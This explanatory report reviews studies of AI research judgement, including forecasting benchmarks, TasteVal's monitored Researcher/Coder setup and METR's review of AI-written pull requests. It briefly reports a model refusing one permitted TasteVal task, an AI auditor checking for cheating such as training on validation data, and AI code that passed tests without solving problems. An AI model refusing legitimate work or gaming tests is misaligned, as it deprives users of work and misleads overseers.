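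In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found that training had the same effect on a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards and trained a model with eight billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to predict which one had scored higher on a given benchmark. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. A version that explained its reasoning before answering was right about 71% of the time.

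The test did not include pairs with nearly equal scores, though. Even in the hardest category, the methods in a pair are about one standard deviation apart, which is a wide gap for entries on a leaderboard. Researchers often have to choose between much closer options.

Newer general models predict the results of AI experiments better than chance without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had models propose changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Half of the proposals were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Bansal and colleagues ran all the proposals, and 269 were usable. Five models then read the current program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

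Because the answers are numbers, Bansal and colleagues measured success with *R*², the share of the variation in the predictions that a straight-line fit to the actual results explains. An *R*² of 1 means the predictions and results lie on a straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The slope in the table is how much the prediction changes, on average, when the actual result increases by one unit.

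| Model | *R*² | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

An *R*² of 0.49 is useful. Under a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that someone who runs only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would get about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. Opus 5.5 did much better at high reasoning effort than at low, where its *R*² was 0.35. Its performance also varied by task, from 0.94 on detecting toxic comments to 0.39 on dog breeds.

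Every slope is below 1, so all five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Any forecaster who can't foresee everything will underestimate the most extreme results, so this is not a reason to scale its predictions up. To estimate the result from a prediction, a user needs the slope in the opposite direction, which equals *R*² divided by the slope in the table. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, so a user should scale its predictions down by about a fifth. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.7 for the other four models.

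The 82% may also overstate how well the models would predict results in ordinary research. Half of the ideas were meant to make results worse, and a model that can recognise a bad idea gets many of those right. In ordinary research nearly every idea is meant to help, so predicting whether an idea will help or hurt may be harder. The tasks also come from old public competitions, and the models may well have read discussions of what worked in them.

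Bansal and colleagues had no human group. Their results show that the best models have some foresight about AI experiments, but not whether an experienced engineer has more. (TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research taste, includes a prediction test too.)

### People and events

In one early test, GPT-4 was about as good as a group of experts at predicting how people would respond in an experiment. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared its forecasts with those of 119 experts for a single large study of emotions and gender. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts, and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

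*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., *Nature*, 2026) reports a much broader test, covering 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and nearly 120,000 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer in the role of many different Americans, with and without the experimental treatment, and took the difference as the predicted effect instead of asking the model for a forecast.

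These predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are hard to match because averaging many people's forecasts cancels out some of their individual errors. In a second set of 15 very large studies, GPT-4's correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled experts. The *Nature* version claims only similar accuracy, but an earlier working paper on the project, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 and described the model as "equaling or surpassing" human forecasters.

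The *Nature* paper also reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Correlation does not reveal this error, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. A researcher can ignore the error when predicting which message will persuade people best, but not when deciding how many participants to recruit, since small effects take larger samples to detect.

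The most direct contests between AI and skilled human forecasters are about real-world events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots can search the news but can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten professionals. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions, which avoids the selection problem in Wen and colleagues' best-researcher figure.

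| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The spring result, which Wilson (2026) describes in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, has a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4, so it is compatible with a modest lead for either side but not with a gap close to 2025's. The summer difference was even smaller and could also easily be due to chance.

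The best people still beat the best bots as individuals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), professionals take the top four places on the individual leaderboard, but bots hold four of the top ten, up from one in spring. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster de Neufville writes that he thinks the best models are now close to the best people, though in 2025 he wrote that they couldn't compete. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the Metaculus scores support it. Most of the questions, though, are about politics, business and world affairs. Forecasting them well requires following the news and knowing how often such things happen, which is different from the technical knowledge needed to predict whether a new alloy will crack.

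### Citations and journal decisions

Running experiments is expensive, so some researchers use outcomes that already exist in large numbers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) uses citations. Its benchmark, SciJudgeBench, presents the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, and the judge has to pick the one with more citations. After training on about 720,000 such pairs, a model with 30 billion parameters was right 82.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. The trained model scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period its training pairs covered.

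Each training pair matches a highly cited paper with one cited far less, and the abstracts usually state what the papers found. A judge may therefore only need to recognise an important result or a fashionable topic, which is easier than judging the promise of an untested idea. Models have done much worse without those advantages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were shown only the core ideas, without the results, of 38 papers on one narrow topic, training language models by reinforcement learning. All three were poor at ranking the papers by how quickly they gathered citations.

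Citations also measure things other than quality. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations build up over years and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. They instead sorted papers into four tiers by the standing of the journal that published them, and asked judges to predict each paper's tier from only its research question and theoretical framing.

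In management research, Gong and colleagues compared models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A small model that they trained on 4,479 past papers was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the experts' majority vote and an average of 31.1% for 11 leading models without this training. The trained models were also more confident when they were right, unlike the models in SciPredict. Gong and colleagues also trained models for seven other fields, where the best model's score ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, but they had no human baselines for those fields.

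The test setup favoured the model more than it appears to. Gong and colleagues trained the model on thousands of examples of which questions appear in which tier, while the experts relied on their general sense of quality and got no practice. An expert who thought a top journal had published a dull paper would lose a point for saying so. The majority vote also drew on only about three expert ratings per proposal. The study is good evidence that training can teach a model what journals select, but weaker evidence that the model recognises good research better than editors do.

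Editors and referees decide what a journal accepts, so acceptance is a delayed form of expert opinion. Predicting it therefore has most of the problems of scoring by agreement, including rewarding an AI for sharing the experts' mistakes. One advantage is that the AI can judge a paper before the field does. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tests this on finance papers. Papers that a model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the three leading finance journals within two years. This was an increase of only 2.9 percentage points, because few papers are published there. The authors' universities and past publications did not predict success in this sample, so the model probably wasn't just recognising prestige.

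### Memorised results, leaked clues and publication bias

A model that has read the result of an experiment can recall it instead of predicting it. Suppose a model has no foresight but remembers the answers to 20% of a set of two-way questions. It would get those right and guess half of the other 80% correctly, scoring 60%, the same as the best researchers in Wen and colleagues' study.

The usual protection is to test a model only on results from after its training data end, but the same results may not be safe for testing later models. SciPredict's questions come from papers that appeared after March 2025, so they weren't in the training data of the models it tested. A model with training data from 2026 may have been trained on those papers. If it scored 50% on SciPredict, it would be hard to know how much of the improvement came from better judgement. Developers also rarely disclose all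 of their training data, and as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, a date limit can't guarantee that a commercial model wasn't trained on a paper.

Researchers can test directly whether a model has memorised the results. Luo and colleagues did this for BrainBench and, according to PsyPost's *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries*, concluded that memorisation did not explain the models' success. Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analysed experiments that had not been published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data, and the correlations remained high. People can remember results too, so Wen and colleagues asked the researchers in their study whether they had read about the methods before, and discarded three answers from people who knew both methods.

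Leaked clues are harder to remove, because whoever writes the description of an experiment usually knows how it turned out. They may describe the winning method with more care, or mention a measurement only because it proved important. Wen and colleagues tried to reduce these clues by describing each older method from its own original paper instead of from the paper that had beaten it. They also had a language model suggest 289 superficial features that might give the answer away, such as more complicated mathematics. Their system was right 81% of the time on average when such a feature pointed to the winner, and 69% of the time when it pointed to the loser. The system seems to use some of these clues, but most of its accuracy doesn't depend on them.

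ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, and in July 2026 its operators announced that the two had likely reached parity (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). On some questions, however, the forecasters are given the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. That price is already a good forecast, so a system can score well by repeating it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August, including the superforecasters, had beaten the market price by more than luck could explain. A tie on these questions may therefore show only that both sides stayed close to the same price.

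Publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes, can favour the AI even if it has never seen the results and the descriptions contain no clues to them. Suppose new methods win 90% of published comparisons but only 40% of all the comparisons researchers attempt. A judge who always backs the new method would be right 90% of the time on a test made from published papers, but only 40% of the time in a laboratory. A researcher who has learned from experience that most ideas fail would look like a poor judge on the test made from papers. Models learn mainly from published work, and the problem gets worse when researchers train them on thousands of published comparisons and then test them on others from the same literature.

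Wen and colleagues checked for the simplest form of this bias and found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer method had won or lost. A stronger safeguard is to count every experiment, including the failures. Bansal and colleagues did this by running the experiments themselves. Ashokkumar and colleagues used preregistered experiments, in which researchers record their plans before collecting data, and included some that had never been published.

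Wen and colleagues also tried their system on 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another project, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat an existing method in 21 cases (64%), compared with 77% on the published pairs. Publication bias would produce a drop like this. But a system with a true accuracy of 77% would get 21 or fewer out of 33 right about 6% of the time, so the drop could also be due to chance.

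## Scoring research decisions by the results they produce

A forecast of an experiment's result is useful mainly because it helps someone decide whether to run the experiment. Researchers can also test those decisions directly. A person and an AI each decide what to try, someone carries out both sets of decisions, and whichever of the two gets the better result scores higher.

Results depend on execution as well as judgement, because a bug can ruin a good idea and a skilled programmer can get a decent score from a mediocre one. The comparison is therefore fair only if equally capable people, or the same AI agent, carry out both the AI's and the humans' decisions without knowing who made them.

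### Ideas before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran a test of this kind in which people carried out the ideas. In an earlier study, experts had rated untested ideas for research on language models, and had given higher ratings to those from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, than to those from human researchers. For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from their preferred topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI.

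The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their idea. They could adjust details such as the choice of dataset, but not the method itself. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing which ideas came from the AI.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
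| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

After execution, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, which removed the AI ideas' earlier advantage. The human ideas then scored higher on all four, but with only 43 ideas, that lead could be due to chance.

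The reviewers' comments suggest why the AI ideas lost more points than the human ones. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards they could see whether it had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that nobody had mentioned earlier. Changes to the study designs were a smaller cause. The AI tended to propose ambitious studies with human raters, and in six cases the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money, which made the finished work less convincing. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

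People spent longer carrying out the human ideas, about 113 hours each compared with 94 for the AI ideas. That probably explains little of the result, because the reviewers rated the two groups' code as equally good and equally faithful to the original ideas. The age of the AI agent is a bigger limitation, since ideas from a late-2026 model might hold up much better when carried out.

The study's warning about ratings is less likely to be outdated. An idea's scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so experts who read a proposal learn little about how the finished project will score. For example, the human and AI plans that tied in Liu and colleagues' study might not have tied if they had been carried out.

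The scores given after execution were still opinions, though better informed, and a different person carried out each idea. A test with a measured result and a single executor would avoid both problems.

### TasteVal's division of labour

TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research taste, consists of eight problems in AI research, each with a numerical score. The problems include choosing training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in future training data, but they published one that they had decided not to use.

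In that task, the contestant has about five billion tokens of raw web text, including spam and cookie notices, in nine languages, and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is how well the trained model predicts unseen text, with every language counting equally. There are about 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. Giving Zulu an equal share of the training data would mean repeating its text more than four times, so the contestant has to decide whether that is worthwhile.

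The contestant, whom Jaffe and Sherburn call the Researcher, is either a model or a human expert. The Researcher describes an experiment in words. A separate agent called the Coder, which always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

This isolates the Researcher's judgement only if the Coder makes no research decisions. If the Coder improved a weak plan, the Researcher's score would partly reflect the Coder's judgement. An AI monitor therefore reads every experiment description and rejects any that leaves research decisions to the Coder or dictates the details of the code. A second monitor rejects any report in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to do next.

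The monitors also help protect the final score. After each experiment, the Researcher sees a score on a validation set, a sample of data for checking progress. The final score comes from a separate test set, and the Researcher never sees those results. Seeing them would let the Researcher keep making changes until one happened to suit the test data.

Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for training AI systems, and can last up to 120 hours in total. Time spent thinking while the GPU is idle counts towards the 120 hours but not the 40. A contestant can therefore think at length between experiments but has little GPU time to waste on bad ones.

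The naive baseline is a deliberately weak solution that scores zero. The expert baseline is the best attempt at each task by at least two human experts, so it is harder to beat than a typical expert's score. The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to spend between four and 16 hours reading the relevant literature before they started, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each of 20 models made six attempts at each task.

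### The compute multiplier and the performance multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with experts in two ways, and their example shows how the comparisons differ. Suppose the naive baseline scores 0 and the expert finishes at 1 after 40 GPU hours. A model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5 after 40.

The *compute multiplier* is the compute the expert needed to reach a score divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same score. In this case, it is 40/20 = 2.

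The *performance multiplier* compares the final scores and ignores how quickly the contestants got there. It is

(model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score),

which here is (1.5 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1.5.

If the model finishes below the expert, the compute multiplier uses the model's final score instead. If an expert needed ten hours to reach the score the model reached in 40, the model's multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the experts could match its final score in roughly three hours.

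Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results from each task with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A model that is twice as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another gets an average of 1. The ordinary average would be 1.25, making the model look better than the expert.

The contestants ran their experiments one after another, so a compute multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same hardware, not in the same time on half the hardware. Running many experiments at once leaves fewer chances to learn from one before designing the next.

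The compute multiplier also works less well once models are much better than the experts, because it doesn't count any improvement beyond the experts' best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measure the newest models against Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units, using other models that can be compared with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion rate between two such reference points varied up to ninefold across tasks, so the newest models' compute multipliers are less direct measurements than they appear.

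### How the models compared with the experts

| Contestant | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
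| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose intervals lie entirely above 1. Its compute multiplier is uncertain mainly because there are only eight tasks and results often differ between them by a factor of ten or more. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored every contestant on the other seven, its compute multiplier was 2.25, so the refusal made little difference.

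The performance multiplier compares Opus 5.5 with the experts directly, without converting through Opus 5.0. Opus 5.5 is also ahead on this measure, but the lower end of the interval is only 1.01. The evidence that Opus 5.5 beat the experts is therefore good but not overwhelming, and its lead in final results is much smaller than "2.3 times" suggests.

The two multipliers can differ this much because progress slows during an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on small improvements, a slightly better contestant can pass the expert's final score in half the time.

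The same effect could explain why the two measures have grown at such different rates. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7–5.0). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier nearly tripled while the performance multiplier rose by 13%. AI's research taste is therefore doubling every three months only if taste is measured by how efficiently models reach a given score.

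An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the GPU and all the AI agents involved. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, with pay counted at $119 an hour. A comparison at equal cost might favour the models even more.

Separating the Researcher from the Coder could have lowered the models' scores, because a Researcher that can't see the code may miss something important. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it used the separate Coder, so there is no sign that the split lowered its score.

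The experts may have found the arrangement harder to get used to than Opus 5.5 did. The monitor rejected between five and six of their descriptions per attempt, mostly for being too vague, but only about one description for every two attempts by Opus 5.5. Rejections used no GPU time, though, and no expert ran out of time overall.

Another possible explanation for the models' lead is cheating, such as training on the validation data. An AI auditor checked every attempt and found no cheating in the final submissions of the four leading models. The auditor ran on Opus 5.5, the winning model. People checked the submissions it flagged, but that would not reveal violations it missed.

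### Limits of the TasteVal result

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, and the other evidence on that choice is weaker. *IdeaTaste* treats what researchers went on to publish as the right answer. By that measure, models matched human communities in their broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches.

The scoring is also unusually convenient, because it usually takes less than ten minutes and gives nearly the same result each time, whereas researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress. To test how much this convenience mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, the validation data and all the scores. The Researcher knew only that a hidden score existed and roughly what the goal was.

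On those four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted the harder versions, so 0.54 and 0.057 compare models without a score to experts who had one. The experts would probably have done worse without a score too, which would make 0.54 a lower bound on Opus 5.0's multiplier under equal conditions.

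Both models sensibly built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its prediction of the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a part of its training data that it had set aside, and those scores often predicted the final score poorly. Deciding what to measure is itself a research judgement, which the standard version of TasteVal leaves out.

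None of the models invented a method. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined published parts, and a few changed one of those parts. None of the submissions contained a major new component, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts.

Neither the models nor the experts invented anything in TasteVal, though a lack of invention is sometimes given as a reason to doubt AI's research ability. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified one. Forty GPU hours may be too little for invention to be worthwhile. TasteVal therefore gives no evidence about whether people or models are more inventive.

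Contestants differed more clearly in how they handled chance. Training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement that was smaller. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

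The habit may not have hurt Fable 5.1 much in TasteVal, where the scoring was precise. In a field with noisier measurements, such as biology, a researcher who mistakes a lucky result for progress may build months of work on it, so the experts' caution might matter more there than the models' efficiency.

The result supports the claim that Opus 5.5 is probably better than good human researchers at improving a stated score on a small AI problem through a series of experiments, which is a large part of everyday AI research. No model could outperform them at this a year earlier, and the best models of late 2025 had compute multipliers below 0.3. We don't yet know whether the lead would hold in projects with thousands of GPUs and no agreed measure of success.

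### Do better forecasts lead to better choices?

TasteVal scores a series of decisions together, so it doesn't show which part of a model's judgement improved. The improvement may be in forecasting, since a model that forecasts well can skip experiments that would fail.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this separately with 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. Models read about the earlier experiments in an attempt, including their scores, and predicted the score of the next one. They measured the error relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score would match the last one gave an error of 0.61. Random variation makes an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable, and the best models' errors are about halfway between 0.21 and 0.61.

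The models' error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, so better forecasting alone is unlikely to have caused the jump in compute multipliers after December 2025. The test had no human group, so it doesn't show whether experts would have predicted the scores better.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) examined how well agents choose among experiments they have proposed themselves. Six models read each of seven recent papers on language processing twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. After each reading, the agent or team proposed five small experiments, set a success threshold for each, estimated the chance of passing it and ranked the five. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, and three AI auditors judged how valuable each one had been.

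The agent's top choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. The agent's top choice was the favourite only three percentage points more often (95% interval −8 to 15), and the two were the same experiment in 47% of cases.

The agents may have little ability to rank their own ideas, or they may think of their best idea first, so that the order of writing already reflects their judgement. The early ideas tended to be more obvious, which gives some support to the first explanation. Among the experiments that agents wrote first, 61% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had produced from the paper alone, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. The auditors also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, and they knew the results when they ranked the experiments, so their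 favourite isn't a reliable guide to which experiment was the wisest choice beforehand.

The agents' forecasts were more useful than their rankings. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.192, better than the 0.240 from giving every experiment the success rate seen on the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model, which had read the paper and the proposals but not searched the literature or seen the code, did about as well, so the extra research didn't measurably improve the agents' forecasts.

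Kanke's results also show why the success rate of someone's experiments is a poor measure of taste. A researcher can raise it just by proposing safe experiments with easy thresholds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in non-obvious ways. They also set stricter thresholds, and only 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

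Forecasts help more when a model can consult past experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments from nine AI research settings. A "research world model" is their term for a model that predicts what a proposed change would do in a given setting. Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from each of 16 proposed changes, and the three with the highest predictions were selected. Wang and colleagues calculated the *regret*, the gain from the best of the 16 changes minus the gain from the best of the three selected.

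In one setting, training a small language model, the average regret was as follows, in bits per byte (a measure of how badly a model predicts text).

| How the three changes were selected | Average regret |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0132 |
| Opus 5 without past experiments | 0.0028 |
| The most similar past experiments, without an AI model | 0.0018 |
| Opus 5 with 320 past experiments | 0.0007 |

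Opus 5 avoided most of the regret of random selection using only its general knowledge. Giving it records of past experiments cut the remaining regret by three quarters in this setting and by an average of 58% across five settings. Some of that benefit comes from the records themselves. A simple statistical method that looked up the most similar past experiments beat Opus 5 without records in all five settings. Opus 5 with records beat the simple method in four of them.

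The records also improved predictions far more than extra reasoning effort did. In the same language-model setting, raising Opus 5's effort from lowest to highest increased the correlation between its predicted ranking and the real one from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving it the records at the lowest effort increased the correlation to 0.89.

Wang and colleagues then simulated a longer project in which the model chose three experiments in each of eight rounds as new proposals arrived. After 24 choices, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger if the model had started with records from the same setting, and 11.6% larger with records from other settings. Better forecasts therefore led to better research results, but the benefit was smaller than the drop in regret might suggest. Over many rounds, even a weaker forecaster has a good chance of finding one of the better options.

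These results are compatible with Kanke's. Wang and colleagues gave the model a varied set of options and scored its choices by a measured gain, while Kanke's agents had to rank five of their own ideas by how worthwhile they were. A model could be good at predicting which change will improve a number but poor at deciding which questions are worth answering.

Neither study included people. An engineer who has worked on a system for a year also remembers hundreds of past experiments, so comparing a model that has records with an engineer new to the system would partly measure experience. The comparison would test judgement more fairly if both had the same records and enough time to study them.

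## What pull-request studies measure

Software projects keep unusually detailed records of technical judgement. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, anyone can read reviewers' comments on a pull request to an open-source project and see whether a maintainer accepted ("merged") it. Researchers have used these records, and experiments modelled on them, to study the code AI writes and the reviews it gives.

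Studies of AI-written code measure whether people accept it. The maintainer who reviews the code is the judge, and the AI's judgement shows only in the choices behind the code, such as which files to change and how closely to follow the project's conventions. Only studies of AI reviewers compare judgement directly, because they give people and AI the same job and measure whether AI does it better.

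### Maintainers' verdicts on AI-written code

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of AI programming, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a change. Automated tests then check whether the change works. A maintainer may refuse code that passes every test, so a score of 60% does not mean that the model could deal with 60% of the problems a project faces.

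METR (2026) measured how often this happens. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for 95 of the problems. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the change was to being acceptable. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each change. METR concedes that they could sometimes have guessed, because AI code has a recognisable style and the human-written changes were already part of the projects.

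Those human-written changes served as a check on the maintainers. The projects had already merged all of them, but when the maintainers reviewed 47 of them again without knowing this, they accepted 68%. They rated the changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of the refusals must have been over details. Some may also reflect the artificial conditions, since the reviews lacked the usual automated checks.

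### Dividing by 68%

If maintainers refuse a third of code that was good enough to merge, a model's raw acceptance rate makes its code look worse than it is. METR therefore divides each model's rate by the rate for human changes. A model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets

34% / 68% = 50%,

and the human changes get 100% by definition.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points higher on the automated tests than with the maintainers (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

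METR counted any change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. That seems reasonable, because when maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, they found a valid change for only one problem.

The division gives the true share of good changes only if maintainers never accept bad ones. Suppose they accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% then writes good changes about 41% of the time, so the adjusted figure of 50% is too high.

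The 68% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so a model with an unadjusted score of 34% could have an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But the uncertainty is too small to explain the gap, because even if the true rate for human changes were 54%, the models' adjusted average would be about 42%, well below the 58% that passed the tests.

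METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores, so maintainers' strictness about final details doesn't explain the gap either.

### Why the maintainers refused the code

Some changes did not solve the problem, or contained a bug that the tests had missed. Others solved it but broke something else. The rest worked, but the code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

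The mix of failures changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its changes passed the tests without solving the problem. Maintainers accepted only a few more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 produced a working solution in poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Claude models of its time.

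Only some of these rejections reflect the model's judgement. A bug may be a slip in execution, but ignoring a project's conventions is closer to a failure of judgement, since the model had access to the whole project and still did things differently.

### How far METR's result reaches

In METR's study, maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human changes. This compares first drafts with finished work, because each model had a single attempt, while the human changes had already been through the usual process of review and revision. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks that better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections over quality.

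Other features of the study favoured the models. The maintainers had to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write. The problems were also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study of a few pull requests.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from autumn 2025, so the 24-point gap is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. It would be more useful if the study showed whether the gap was growing or shrinking, but the trend is very uncertain. The table gives METR's estimates of how much faster test scores rose than the maintainers' acceptance rate. A negative number means that the acceptance rate rose faster.

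| Data included | Difference in percentage points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that were the best available at release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx | 21.4 | 7.6 |
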